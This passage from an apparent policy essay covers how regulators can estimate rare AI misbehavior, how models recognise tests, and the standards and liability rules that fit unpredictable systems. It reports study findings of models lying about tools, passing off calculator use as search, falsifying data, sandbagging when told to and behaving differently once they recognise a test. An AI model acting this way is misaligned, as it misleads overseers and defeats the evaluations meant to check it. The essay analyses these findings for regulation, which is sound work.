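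A bigger gap is that the experiment compares test scores only with other test scores, not with data from real use, so it cannot show how well either set predicts what happens after release. Stanovsky and colleagues also argue, mistakenly it seems, that nobody can put an upper limit on the risk because nobody knows which variables affect a model's output. The rule of three requires no knowledge of causes, and Knight's champagne producers could budget for burst bottles without knowing why any one of them burst. A theory of the causes would add confidence about conditions that nobody sampled.

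The group proposes regulating uses instead of models. In high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis and driving, a person would have to oversee the system, and auditors would examine its real outputs. In lower-risk uses, such as summarizing text, users would get warnings. This avoids relying on test scores, but a regulator would still need to know how many of the system's errors the overseer catches. The group recognizes that overseers can start approving outputs without checking them, and wants research on keeping them engaged.

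### Extrapolating to rare behaviors

Tests that find no failures contain more information than the rule of three uses. A model that refuses a request once might comply on the hundredth attempt, because its answers vary. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that each request would produce the unwanted behavior, which they call its elicitation probability. They calculated it from the probabilities the model assigns to words or, with more computation, by sampling many answers to the same request.

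Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. In a set of 1,000 requests, a tester can see how the probability rises from the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000. If it keeps rising in a regular way, the tester can extend the trend to estimate the probability for the worst 1 in 100,000, which is too rare to measure with a set that small.

The regularity follows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a given score falls almost linearly as the score increases at the high end. The highest score among n requests therefore rises roughly linearly with log n. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores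 in the test set and extended it to larger n.

They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

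For safety, forecasts that are too low are worse than ones that are too high. The method underestimated 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones, underestimated 72% of the time. Most requests are harmless, and their average behavior is a poor guide to the worst ones.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer among many would be harmful. This chance can be high even if no single request is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%.

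The method has limits that matter to regulators. It assumes that requests after release will come from the same distribution as the test requests, but attackers adapt to a model and ordinary users find new uses for it. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while popular models answer billions of requests a day. The models tested are now several generations old. Still, a forecast that is usually right within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a behavior that will probably never occur from one that will occur every day.

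Testers can also search for a rare behavior directly, for example by optimizing requests until one produces it. According to Jones and colleagues, such searches can turn up behaviors too rare to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a set of tests for search methods, sets the harder task of finding examples of a behavior that the model would plausibly produce in ordinary use. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples answers until some show the behavior and then trains a copy of the model on them. That baseline needs genuine examples to start from, and finding them takes many samples when the behavior is very rare.

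### Forecasts compared with real use

The best evidence about testing before release comes from forecasts that somebody later checked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made and checked such forecasts for models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took users' real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as fabricating facts or producing hateful content, and the researchers used those rates as forecasts. After release, the same graders measured the rates in real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

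The forecasts were good at predicting whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they were correct about the direction 12 times. Results from a set of deliberately difficult prompts, which OpenAI already used for launch decisions, were correct 7 times. Over all 27 cases, the forecasts were correct 20 times and the results from the difficult prompts 16 times. The typical forecast was also fairly close to the real rate, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research.

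Some individual errors were much larger, as the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show. The table gives a selection from Williams and colleagues, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Real rate, previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
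| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would roughly triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become much rarer, but they became more common. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

A regulator could make a forecast with much less work by assuming that the new model will behave like the old one. Williams and colleagues also tested this approach, and on average it did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score on the study's main measure of accuracy was no better. Many rates had hardly changed, so assuming no change was often nearly right. Among behaviors whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was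 closer for 8 of 11. Those cases matter most, but nobody can identify them before release, so this result supports the method less than it first appears to.

Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real product. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates, some of the large errors remained. They estimate that in a perfectly realistic environment the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They have since fixed one suspected cause, a difference in the software that generated the replies. Changes in what users ask for were a smaller problem, but the models studied were successive releases in one series. A model that could do something quite new might attract different users, and the researchers don't claim their results would hold for it.

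OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure very rare behaviors, those that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Testers could include more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct their estimate for this, but they would need to know which conversations those are.

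The researchers also looked for unknown kinds of harm by having an automated system search the conversations for behaviors not on their list. They know of one significant new misbehavior that appeared in ChatGPT during the period, calculator hacking, which was first seen in GPT-5.1. The system would have found it before release, although the researchers ran this check only in hindsight. After GPT-5.4's release, a similar search of about 700,000 real replies found nothing new. They calculated that this search would have detected any new behavior occurring in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming it never misses a behavior that appears at least ten times.

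So people can find some harms that nobody has listed, as long as the harm occurs in the simulation and they recognize it. This improves on a fixed list of tests, but it doesn't help with harms that don't appear in a transcript. For example, if a model's advice leads someone to stop taking a medicine a month later, the conversation may look ordinary.

### Models that recognize tests

Every estimate so far assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested, threatens that assumption. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own earlier work into tests and real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, largely explained the high rates for traditional tests. GPT-5.2 labeled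 only 5.1% of simulations based on real conversations as tests.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it during the task. In tests designed to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning described the situation as an alignment test in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

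The results for GPT-6 Astra are less encouraging. According to OpenAI, its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the 54,218 simulated coding tasks. The figure was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% for the original work, which came from a mixture of models. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol, but it may have behaved better because it recognized the test. This explanation is less likely given that Astra still received about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness. It remains possible, since OpenAI could exclude only the awareness that the models put into words.

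Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting for how long the model reasons and 50.6% at a higher one. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of a further 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, the rate under those instructions is below 1.5 in 10,000. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given the high awareness and the short time for testing. More runs would not help much, because they reduce sampling error but not the error that arises when a model behaves differently in tests.

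In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on long tasks in which the model runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. One might expect the opposite from a model that recognizes a test, since cars that manufacturers programmed to detect emissions tests polluted less during them.

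Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Stating that the task was a test made no significant difference. Telling a model the test's purpose substantially improved its performance if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened it if not. The models that most often described the purpose incorrectly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue despite a warning that it would otherwise respect.

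If this holds more widely, regulators cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behavior is always somewhat worse than test behavior, because the error can go in either direction depending on what the model takes the test to be about. The best available remedy is probably to make tests resemble real use and check the results after release. That becomes harder as models improve. OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks was fairly realistic. When a judge was asked to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Astra still showed much more awareness in the simulation than the original traffic had.

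### What a model is able to do

Regulators also want to know what a model can do at all, for example whether it can break into a well-protected computer system. A single success proves that it can, but testers may fail a thousand times only because they did not find the right approach. The rule of three is of little use here, because regulators need to know what the most skilled and persistent user could achieve, and no sample of ordinary attempts shows that.

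The measured risk also depends on how many attempts a test allows. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in material such as web pages could trick GPT-6 Astra into harmful actions. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test that allowed one attempt would have given a lower figure, and real attackers can try more than 15 times.

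A low score can also be deliberate. OpenAI found that Astra could perform badly in tests without detection when instructed to do so. Because Astra was following instructions, this does not show that it would deliberately underperform without being told to. Still, a regulator should not treat a poor result as proof that a model lacks an ability.

Companies sometimes anticipate a capability correctly. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI judged that the model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI tightened its security and later concluded that Astra had reached that level. One correct judgment is little evidence of how reliable such judgments are, but it shows that a developer can act on a capability it only suspects, as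 several did over biological weapons in 2025.

### Who can make the estimates

The most accurate forecasts of everyday misbehavior depend on recent private conversations, which only the developer has. Williams and colleagues tested how well an outsider could do with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. For kinds of misbehavior that graders judge partly from a model's private reasoning, the average error was a factor of 2.5 with access to that reasoning and 3.1 without it, although the difference could be due to chance. An outside auditor could therefore roughly estimate how common a behavior is, but might not notice if its rate doubled.

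Limited access also restricts tests of rarer and more serious behavior. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's reasoning for two of them. It could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of an older model.

A regulator that cannot make its own forecasts could require companies to register theirs before release and publish the results afterwards. OpenAI's study shows why registration matters. The researchers filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 in a public registry on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and filed new ones on April 20, after improving the simulation but before looking at the real rates. After seeing the results, they found two mistakes that had both made their method look better than it was. One was a copying error that put the previous model's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.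 The April forecasts had appeared more accurate on average than assuming no change from the previous model, though not by a statistically significant margin, and the corrections removed that advantage.

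## Writing standards for behavior that cannot be specified

If a model is forecast to lie about its tools in 200 of every 100,000 replies, someone still has to turn that estimate into a rule for its developer. The rule can set an acceptable rate, require a design that would achieve it, or specify how the developer must look for the problem. These are different types of standard, and writing each one requires different knowledge.

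### What the rule-writer has to know

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) matches each type of standard to a stage of a firm's work, with management-based rules applying to planning, design standards to the actions that follow, and performance standards to the results. The best type depends on what the government can easily find out. If it can measure the results, it can set a performance standard and leave the method to the firm. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, it can identify one good method and require every firm to use it. If the results are hard to measure and the firms differ, it can still require them to study their own risks and act on what they find.

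A design standard can fail even when everyone complies. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), give the example of a rule that forbids AI developers to use race as a variable. A model can still discriminate by race if it learns from zip codes, which often correlate with race. To prevent this, a regulator would have to know every variable that can stand in for race in every dataset. The ban could even do harm by preventing developers from checking their models for discrimination.

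A performance standard could instead limit the difference in loan approvals between racial groups. The regulator wouldn't need to know how the model discriminates, but would have to choose a measure of fairness, defend it, and obtain records of the decisions.

### Why crash tests work

Regulators can set performance standards for cars because known physics relates crash tests to crashes on the road. The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so a car has four times as much energy to absorb in a crash at 100 km/h as at 50 km/h. Engineers also know how a car's frame bends and where the force goes. They can therefore use a few laboratory crashes to learn about thousands of collisions that nobody has staged.

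The theory helps only with collisions that resemble the test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, runs a "small overlap" test in which only one front corner of the car hits a barrier. The original test, on the driver's side, improved cars. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles since IIHS introduced the test, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating. But improving a car's score did not necessarily protect the front passenger. *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports on seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings that IIHS crashed on the passenger's side at 40 mph. Only one did well enough for a good rating, and the others ranged from poor to acceptable.

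*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three conditions a safety test must meet to predict how a model will behave in use. The sample must be large enough, the inputs must represent real use, and a pass must be evidence that the model has an underlying safety property rather than that it has learned to pass the test. Testers can meet the first condition by running more tests and come close to the second by using recent conversations as inputs, but to meet the third they need some understanding of why the model passed. Coglianese and Crum describe how a model that reads chest X-rays might classify them by the timestamps in the corners of the images instead of by what they show of the patient's chest. It could score very well on scans from one hospital and fail at another that prints its timestamps differently.

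Bengio and colleagues note a similar problem with language models, which can use shortcuts to find the right answers to multiple-choice questions, inflating their scores. They also cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong test results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

For some of the most serious dangers, a regulator would have no public test to adopt. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers and outside evaluators run their own tests for some of these abilities, but a legal standard needs a passing score and a test that different people can repeat.

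### Volkswagen's emissions software

A performance standard can also fail when the harm is familiar and easy to measure. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, according to EPA's *Volkswagen Violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the case covered about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016.

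EPA certified the Volkswagen Jetta diesel to a precise limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, compared with 1.25 grams for diesel cars under the rules of the mid-1990s to mid-2000s. At worst, a car could pass the modern test and emit 2.8 grams per mile on the road, forty times its limit and more than twice what the old rules allowed. EPA warns that the limits from the two periods are hard to compare exactly, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

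The people who programmed these cars could predict how they would behave. The standard failed because regulators measured emissions in a setting that the software could recognize. They discovered the software only after an independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. American law also prohibited "defeat devices", meaning any device that bypasses or disables a required part of the emissions controls. This design standard did not depend on test results, and EPA could enforce it without showing that the pollution had hurt anyone.

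A similar ban would do less for AI. A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently even if no engineer intended it to, and there may be no separate piece of software for an inspector to find. A performance standard for such a model would have to rely at least partly on samples of its behavior in real use.

### The argument for management-based rules

Coglianese and Crum think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for most design and performance standards. Companies use it to drive cars, recommend films and look for tumors. Even two models built for the same purpose can differ in their structure, data and training. To set the right methods or results in advance, regulators would have to predict how AI will change and be used. Coglianese and Crum compare such rules to highway guardrails, which help only if the road stays where it is. They prefer a leash, which lets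 a dog explore while a person holds the other end.

A company would have to document what its AI system is for, identify how it could fail, reduce those risks, check the results and revise the plan. The regulator could inspect the documents or require an outside audit. To decide which systems need this treatment, it helps to ask whether a person doing the same job would need regulation and what the worst outcome could be. The worst outcome might be a canceled subscription for a film recommender and a road accident for a pizza delivery robot.

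They concede in a footnote that performance tests can still work for AI with a narrow, well-defined task, or for AI inside a larger system that people already know how to test. An AI-assisted brake, for example, should have to pass the same test as any other brake. They also accept specific rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give the number of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves. The concession covers much of the AI that can injure people directly, including driving software and many medical devices, so their argument is most convincing for general-purpose models.

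The variety of AI less clearly rules out design standards for making frontier models, since only a few companies make them and their methods are fairly similar. The bigger obstacle seems to be that these methods change, so one that a regulator requires this year may be obsolete before the rule takes effect.

In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman crossing a street at night. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify what she was, and the person monitoring the car was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that management-based regulation might have prevented the death, because an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible, but the missing test is easier to identify after the accident than it would have been beforehand, when a reviewer could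 have requested many other tests.

The approach assumes that a company knows more about its risks than the regulator does. This is usually true of a food-processing company. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) questions whether it is true of a company that uses AI agents, which choose their own means of reaching a goal and act without human approval at each step. Suppose a bank buys an agent from a firm that built it on another company's model. The model's developer knows many of the model's weaknesses but not what the bank will use the agent for, and the bank may never hear of those weaknesses. A danger may also arise only from the combination of the model, the agent and the bank's use of it, in which case none of the three companies could have found it alone.

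Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but also regulate the developer and the intermediate firm according to what each knows and controls. If only the bank had a duty to plan, its plan would have large gaps. The rule would also need to make companies share information about known failures, which they often keep confidential for commercial reasons.

### Evidence from pollution and food

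The best evidence on management-based rules comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to review their processes and plan how to reduce toxic pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compares changes at plants under these laws with changes at other plants, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

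The comparison matters because pollution was also falling where no such law applied. Massachusetts credited its planning law with part of a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and an 87% fall in emissions. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without comparable laws also did better than the national average. Bennear's method removes trends that all states shared, but it can't fully rule out that the 14 states differed in other ways. The data on releases also came from the plants themselves.

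A later study, Ramirez Harrington's *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, found a similar pattern. It followed factories owned by S&P 500 companies from 1991 to 2001 and found that they took more steps to prevent pollution in states with mandatory planning and reporting. Planning helped even though the Massachusetts law did not require firms to carry out their plans. Apparently some managers had never looked for worthwhile savings until they had to plan.

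The record in food safety is more mixed. From the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants had to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under HACCP, a plant lists what could contaminate its food at each step, picks the steps where it can control the danger, and sets a limit for each. For cooked sausage, one such step is cooking, and the limit is a minimum temperature. The plant must also decide what to do if it breaches a limit, and keep records that inspectors can read.

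After the change, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) found *Salmonella* about 10% to 60% less often in every kind of meat it reported on. The combined rate of illness from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after comparisons do not control for anything else that changed. The evidence on chemical accidents has the same weakness. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the two federal planning rules date from 1992 and 1996, so half of that period came before either rule.

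Many food companies complied only on paper or did not comply at all. When USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44. Of those, 42 had not finished analyzing their hazards, the step that everything else depends on. USDA had inspectors at every plant, but most could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was good. Staff in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans.

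FDA seafood inspectors visited each processor only about once a year. In about half of the visits, the production line they had come to see wasn't running, so they checked the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors still had plans that didn't comply. Even a complete plan may omit the worst problems. Coglianese and Lazer observe that the dangers only a firm's own experts could find are often the easiest for it to conceal.

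If both the violations and the fall in *Salmonella* were typical, even badly kept plans may have done some good. But the plants may also have improved for other reasons, such as publicity about food poisoning. The pollution studies make the first explanation more believable, but they can't establish that it holds for food.

The evidence is limited in ways that matter for AI, because all these rules dealt with harms that people could already name and with outcomes common enough to count. It concerns harms whose rates were unknown, and offers little on unknown kinds of harm. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn that the effect of management-based rules on catastrophic risk can be hard to measure, and observe that regulators usually combine them with rules about specific dangers. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese says the evidence of long-term benefits is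 less clear, and that firms that start out taking the rules seriously may end up just filling in forms.

### Limiting the damage instead of the behavior

Some design standards require little prediction because they limit how much harm a failure can do. If an AI agent can spend at most $500 a day from its owner's account, the owner cannot lose more than $182,500 a year through its spending, whatever the agent does. In general, if there are at most n failures and each causes a loss of at most L, the total loss is at most nL, and nobody has to estimate the probability of a failure.

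Nuclear engineers apply the same idea to reactors. Most power reactors stand inside a containment, a sealed structure of steel and concrete that holds in radioactive material if the fuel melts. Its designers don't have to list every fault that could lead to melting. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused part of the core to melt, but the containment kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable structure.

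Designers of a containment don't have to predict every cause of an accident, but they still have to predict how much heat and pressure the containment must withstand, and those predictions can be wrong. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. Pressure in the damaged reactors' containments rose above what the designers had allowed for, and radioactive material escaped.

Stock exchanges limit the speed of losses. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes. They do so again at 13%, except late in the day, and close for the day at 20%. The rule applies whether the cause is a war, a rumor or a faulty trading program. It halted trading four times in March 2020. The pauses give people time to think and correct errors, but they don't restore lost value.

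Trading halts can also change the behavior they are supposed to contain. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The halt took effect on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Critics blamed investors who had rushed to sell before the market closed. Traders respond to the rules, and some AI models may too, whereas a reactor behaves the same however strong the walls around it are.

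For an AI agent, the equivalent is a limit on what it can reach. Its operator can run it on a computer with no outside connection, give it a copy of a database instead of the original, or require a person to approve payments and deletions. These limits should work even if the model does not follow instructions. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, clearer instructions against using the internet made malicious actions much rarer but did not eliminate them.

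The limits on an agent have to get stronger as models become more capable, because software enforces most of them and models have already found unknown flaws in software, as Singer and colleagues report in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. Agents can also recruit other agents, as Reed and colleagues note, so a limit on one needs to cover any it recruits. Tighter limits make an agent less useful, which gives companies a reason to loosen them as they come to trust it.

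Many harms also come from the function a system needs to keep in order to be useful. A medical chatbot with no access to other systems can still persuade someone to stop taking a medicine, because its purpose is to give advice. Small losses can also add up. If 10,000 agents with the $500 limit made the same mistake on the same day, they could together lose $5 million. Limits on access don't bind a user who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer. This kind of standard is most useful when harm requires money, equipment or access that somebody controls, and least useful when the harm consists of information.

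### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU AI Act combines all these types of standard. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and classes other uses as high-risk because they could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, high-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing credit and controlling safety equipment in transport.

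Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems will have to run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management over a system's whole life, which Coglianese and Crum read as management-based regulation. The article covers foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and requires providers to look for new ones after release. Article 10 is closer to a design standard, because it regulates the statistical properties of the data that developers use. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt a system, which partly limits consequences. Article 15 resembles a performance standard, but it requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and sets no number.

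Stanovsky and colleagues complain that AI rules use words such as "robust" and "reliable" without defining them, and leave the test methods for later. In the EU, lawmakers left that work to technical committees at two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU officially approves a standard, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal duty. The committees have not finished. Their requirements must apply to systems as different as exam software and surgical robots, and no one has a settled way to measure some of the qualities the law names.

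The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year's amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Companies had argued that they could not prepare for requirements that nobody had written down. A ban on a named practice doesn't require a committee to agree first on how to measure accuracy, and eight of the Act's nine bans took effect in February 2025 with only guidelines from the Commission to explain them. The ninth, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, followed in December 2026.

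The postponement probably covers more than it needed to. A company can list its system's risks, keep records and appoint someone to oversee it before the technical standards exist. Lawmakers could have started those duties on time and delayed only the ones that depend on an agreed measurement. Delaying everything may, however, have spared companies from building costly procedures that the final standards would make useless. When the duties apply, providers will assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, so authorities will struggle, as the meat inspectors did, to tell a good plan from one that is merely complete.

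### California's published frameworks

SB 53 avoids the wait for technical standards by letting each company write its own. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they identify and assess catastrophic risks, according to the National Law Review. The framework must describe the company's governance, safeguards and cybersecurity, how its practices relate to national and international standards, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer of any size must publish a report on it that summarizes any assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that companies may remove details from their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity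 or national security.

This is a fairly pure form of management-based regulation. The state doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or specify which tests a company must run. Unlike Massachusetts under its pollution law, California requires companies to follow their plans. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

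SB 53 does not require regular independent checks of a framework. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, which would have been the bill's most direct limit on consequences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it would place a blanket restriction on uses of frontier AI and did not fit the pace of technological change, according to the legal publication Lawfare. SB 53 left out both requirements, along with safety procedures before training, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

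The state therefore has to rely largely on published documents, incident reports and company insiders willing to speak up. These checks are weaker than those of USDA, which had inspectors in every meat plant and still found that 42 of 47 plants had not completed their hazard analysis. Publication helps to some extent, because researchers and journalists can compare a company's framework with its conduct, which nobody could do with the confidential plans in Massachusetts. But outsiders cannot check the passages a company has removed.

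The penalty may also encourage vagueness. Proving that a company broke a promise to delay a release after a particular test result is much easier than proving that it failed to "consider appropriate safeguards." The fine is a weak reason to be careful, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company just above the revenue threshold, but lawyers may still advise against precise commitments. Singer and colleagues list the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law. If the state accepts vague frameworks, the Attorney General will have little to enforce.

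## Setting liability for harm that nobody foresaw

After a serious accident, a court can order a company to pay far more than a fine of $1 million. Damages rise with the harm, and legislators don't have to describe the accident in advance because courts decide cases after the harm occurs. This makes liability attractive for unpredictable products, but the prospect of paying damages affects only companies that think they might cause the harm.

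### Deterring a harm that nobody expects

Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, a survey of economic work on accident law, traces this objection to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In 1975 Calabresi argued that it makes no sense to threaten people with liability for a harm to which they assign zero probability. If a company believes a harm of size H has probability q, it will spend at most qH to prevent it. When q is zero, it will spend nothing, however large H is and whatever the true probability. In 1980 Steven Shavell extended the argument to harms that people consider possible but far less likely than they really are. Liability for such harms changes behavior so little that it may not be worth the cost of the lawsuits.

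On this view, courts should excuse accidents that the injurer did not foresee, and they sometimes do. In the 1928 American case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a railroad employee carelessly caused a passenger's parcel to fall. Fireworks inside it exploded, and a set of scales fell on a woman standing some distance away. The employees did not know what was in the parcel, and the court held that the railroad did not have to pay. Most economists who have written about the case agree with the result.

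According to Shavell, a company should still be liable for a danger it knows about, even if the chance of harm is one in a million. The threat of liability will make the company only slightly more careful, which is all that such a small danger warrants.

There are two good replies to Calabresi and Shavell, who both partly accept the second. The first is that people can expect surprises without knowing what they will be. Ben-Shahar's example is handing a loaded gun to a child, which could go wrong in many ways that nobody would think to list. Liability for all of them discourages people from doing it. Suppose that one in ten of a company's past AI models caused an unforeseen harm costing about $50 million. If the company is liable for such harms, it should expect to pay an average of $5 million per new model, and it won't release a model worth less than that. It therefore releases fewer models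 whose benefits don't cover the unforeseen harm they cause, though it gets no better at preventing any particular harm.

The other reply is that what a company foresees depends partly on how hard it looks for risks. Holding a company liable for harms it did not anticipate gives it a reason to look, rather than letting it gain by not looking. Ben-Shahar therefore proposes to replace unforeseeability with "expensive foreseeability", under which courts would excuse only risks that would have cost too much to discover.

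Courts already reject the excuse that harm was unforeseeable when only its size was surprising. Under the "eggshell skull" rule, someone who carelessly injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the whole injury. Suppose 99 victims of a product each lose $10,000 and one loses $1 million, for an average of $19,900. If courts capped the $1 million claim at $10,000 because nobody could have expected more, the maker would pay for about half of the harm and would take too little care. The rule suits harms with an unknown rate or severity, since the maker has to cover the average loss without predicting any one case.

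### A worked example

Suppose a new product has a 5% chance of containing a hidden defect that will cause $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would find the defect, and fixing it would cost another $2 million. The company cannot fix the defect without finding it first.

Testing costs $1 million plus a 5% chance of spending another $2 million, or $1.1 million in expectation. Not testing carries a 5% chance of $100 million in harm, or $5 million in expectation. The test is therefore worthwhile, but whether the company runs it depends on the liability rule and on how much the company can pay.

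| Rule and company | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, ample assets | $1.1m | $5m | Yes |
| Negligence that excuses untested harms, ample assets | $1.1m | $0 | No |
| Negligence that counts a failure to test as careless, ample assets | $1.1m | $5m | Yes |
| Strict liability, assets of $10m | $1.1m | $0.5m | No |

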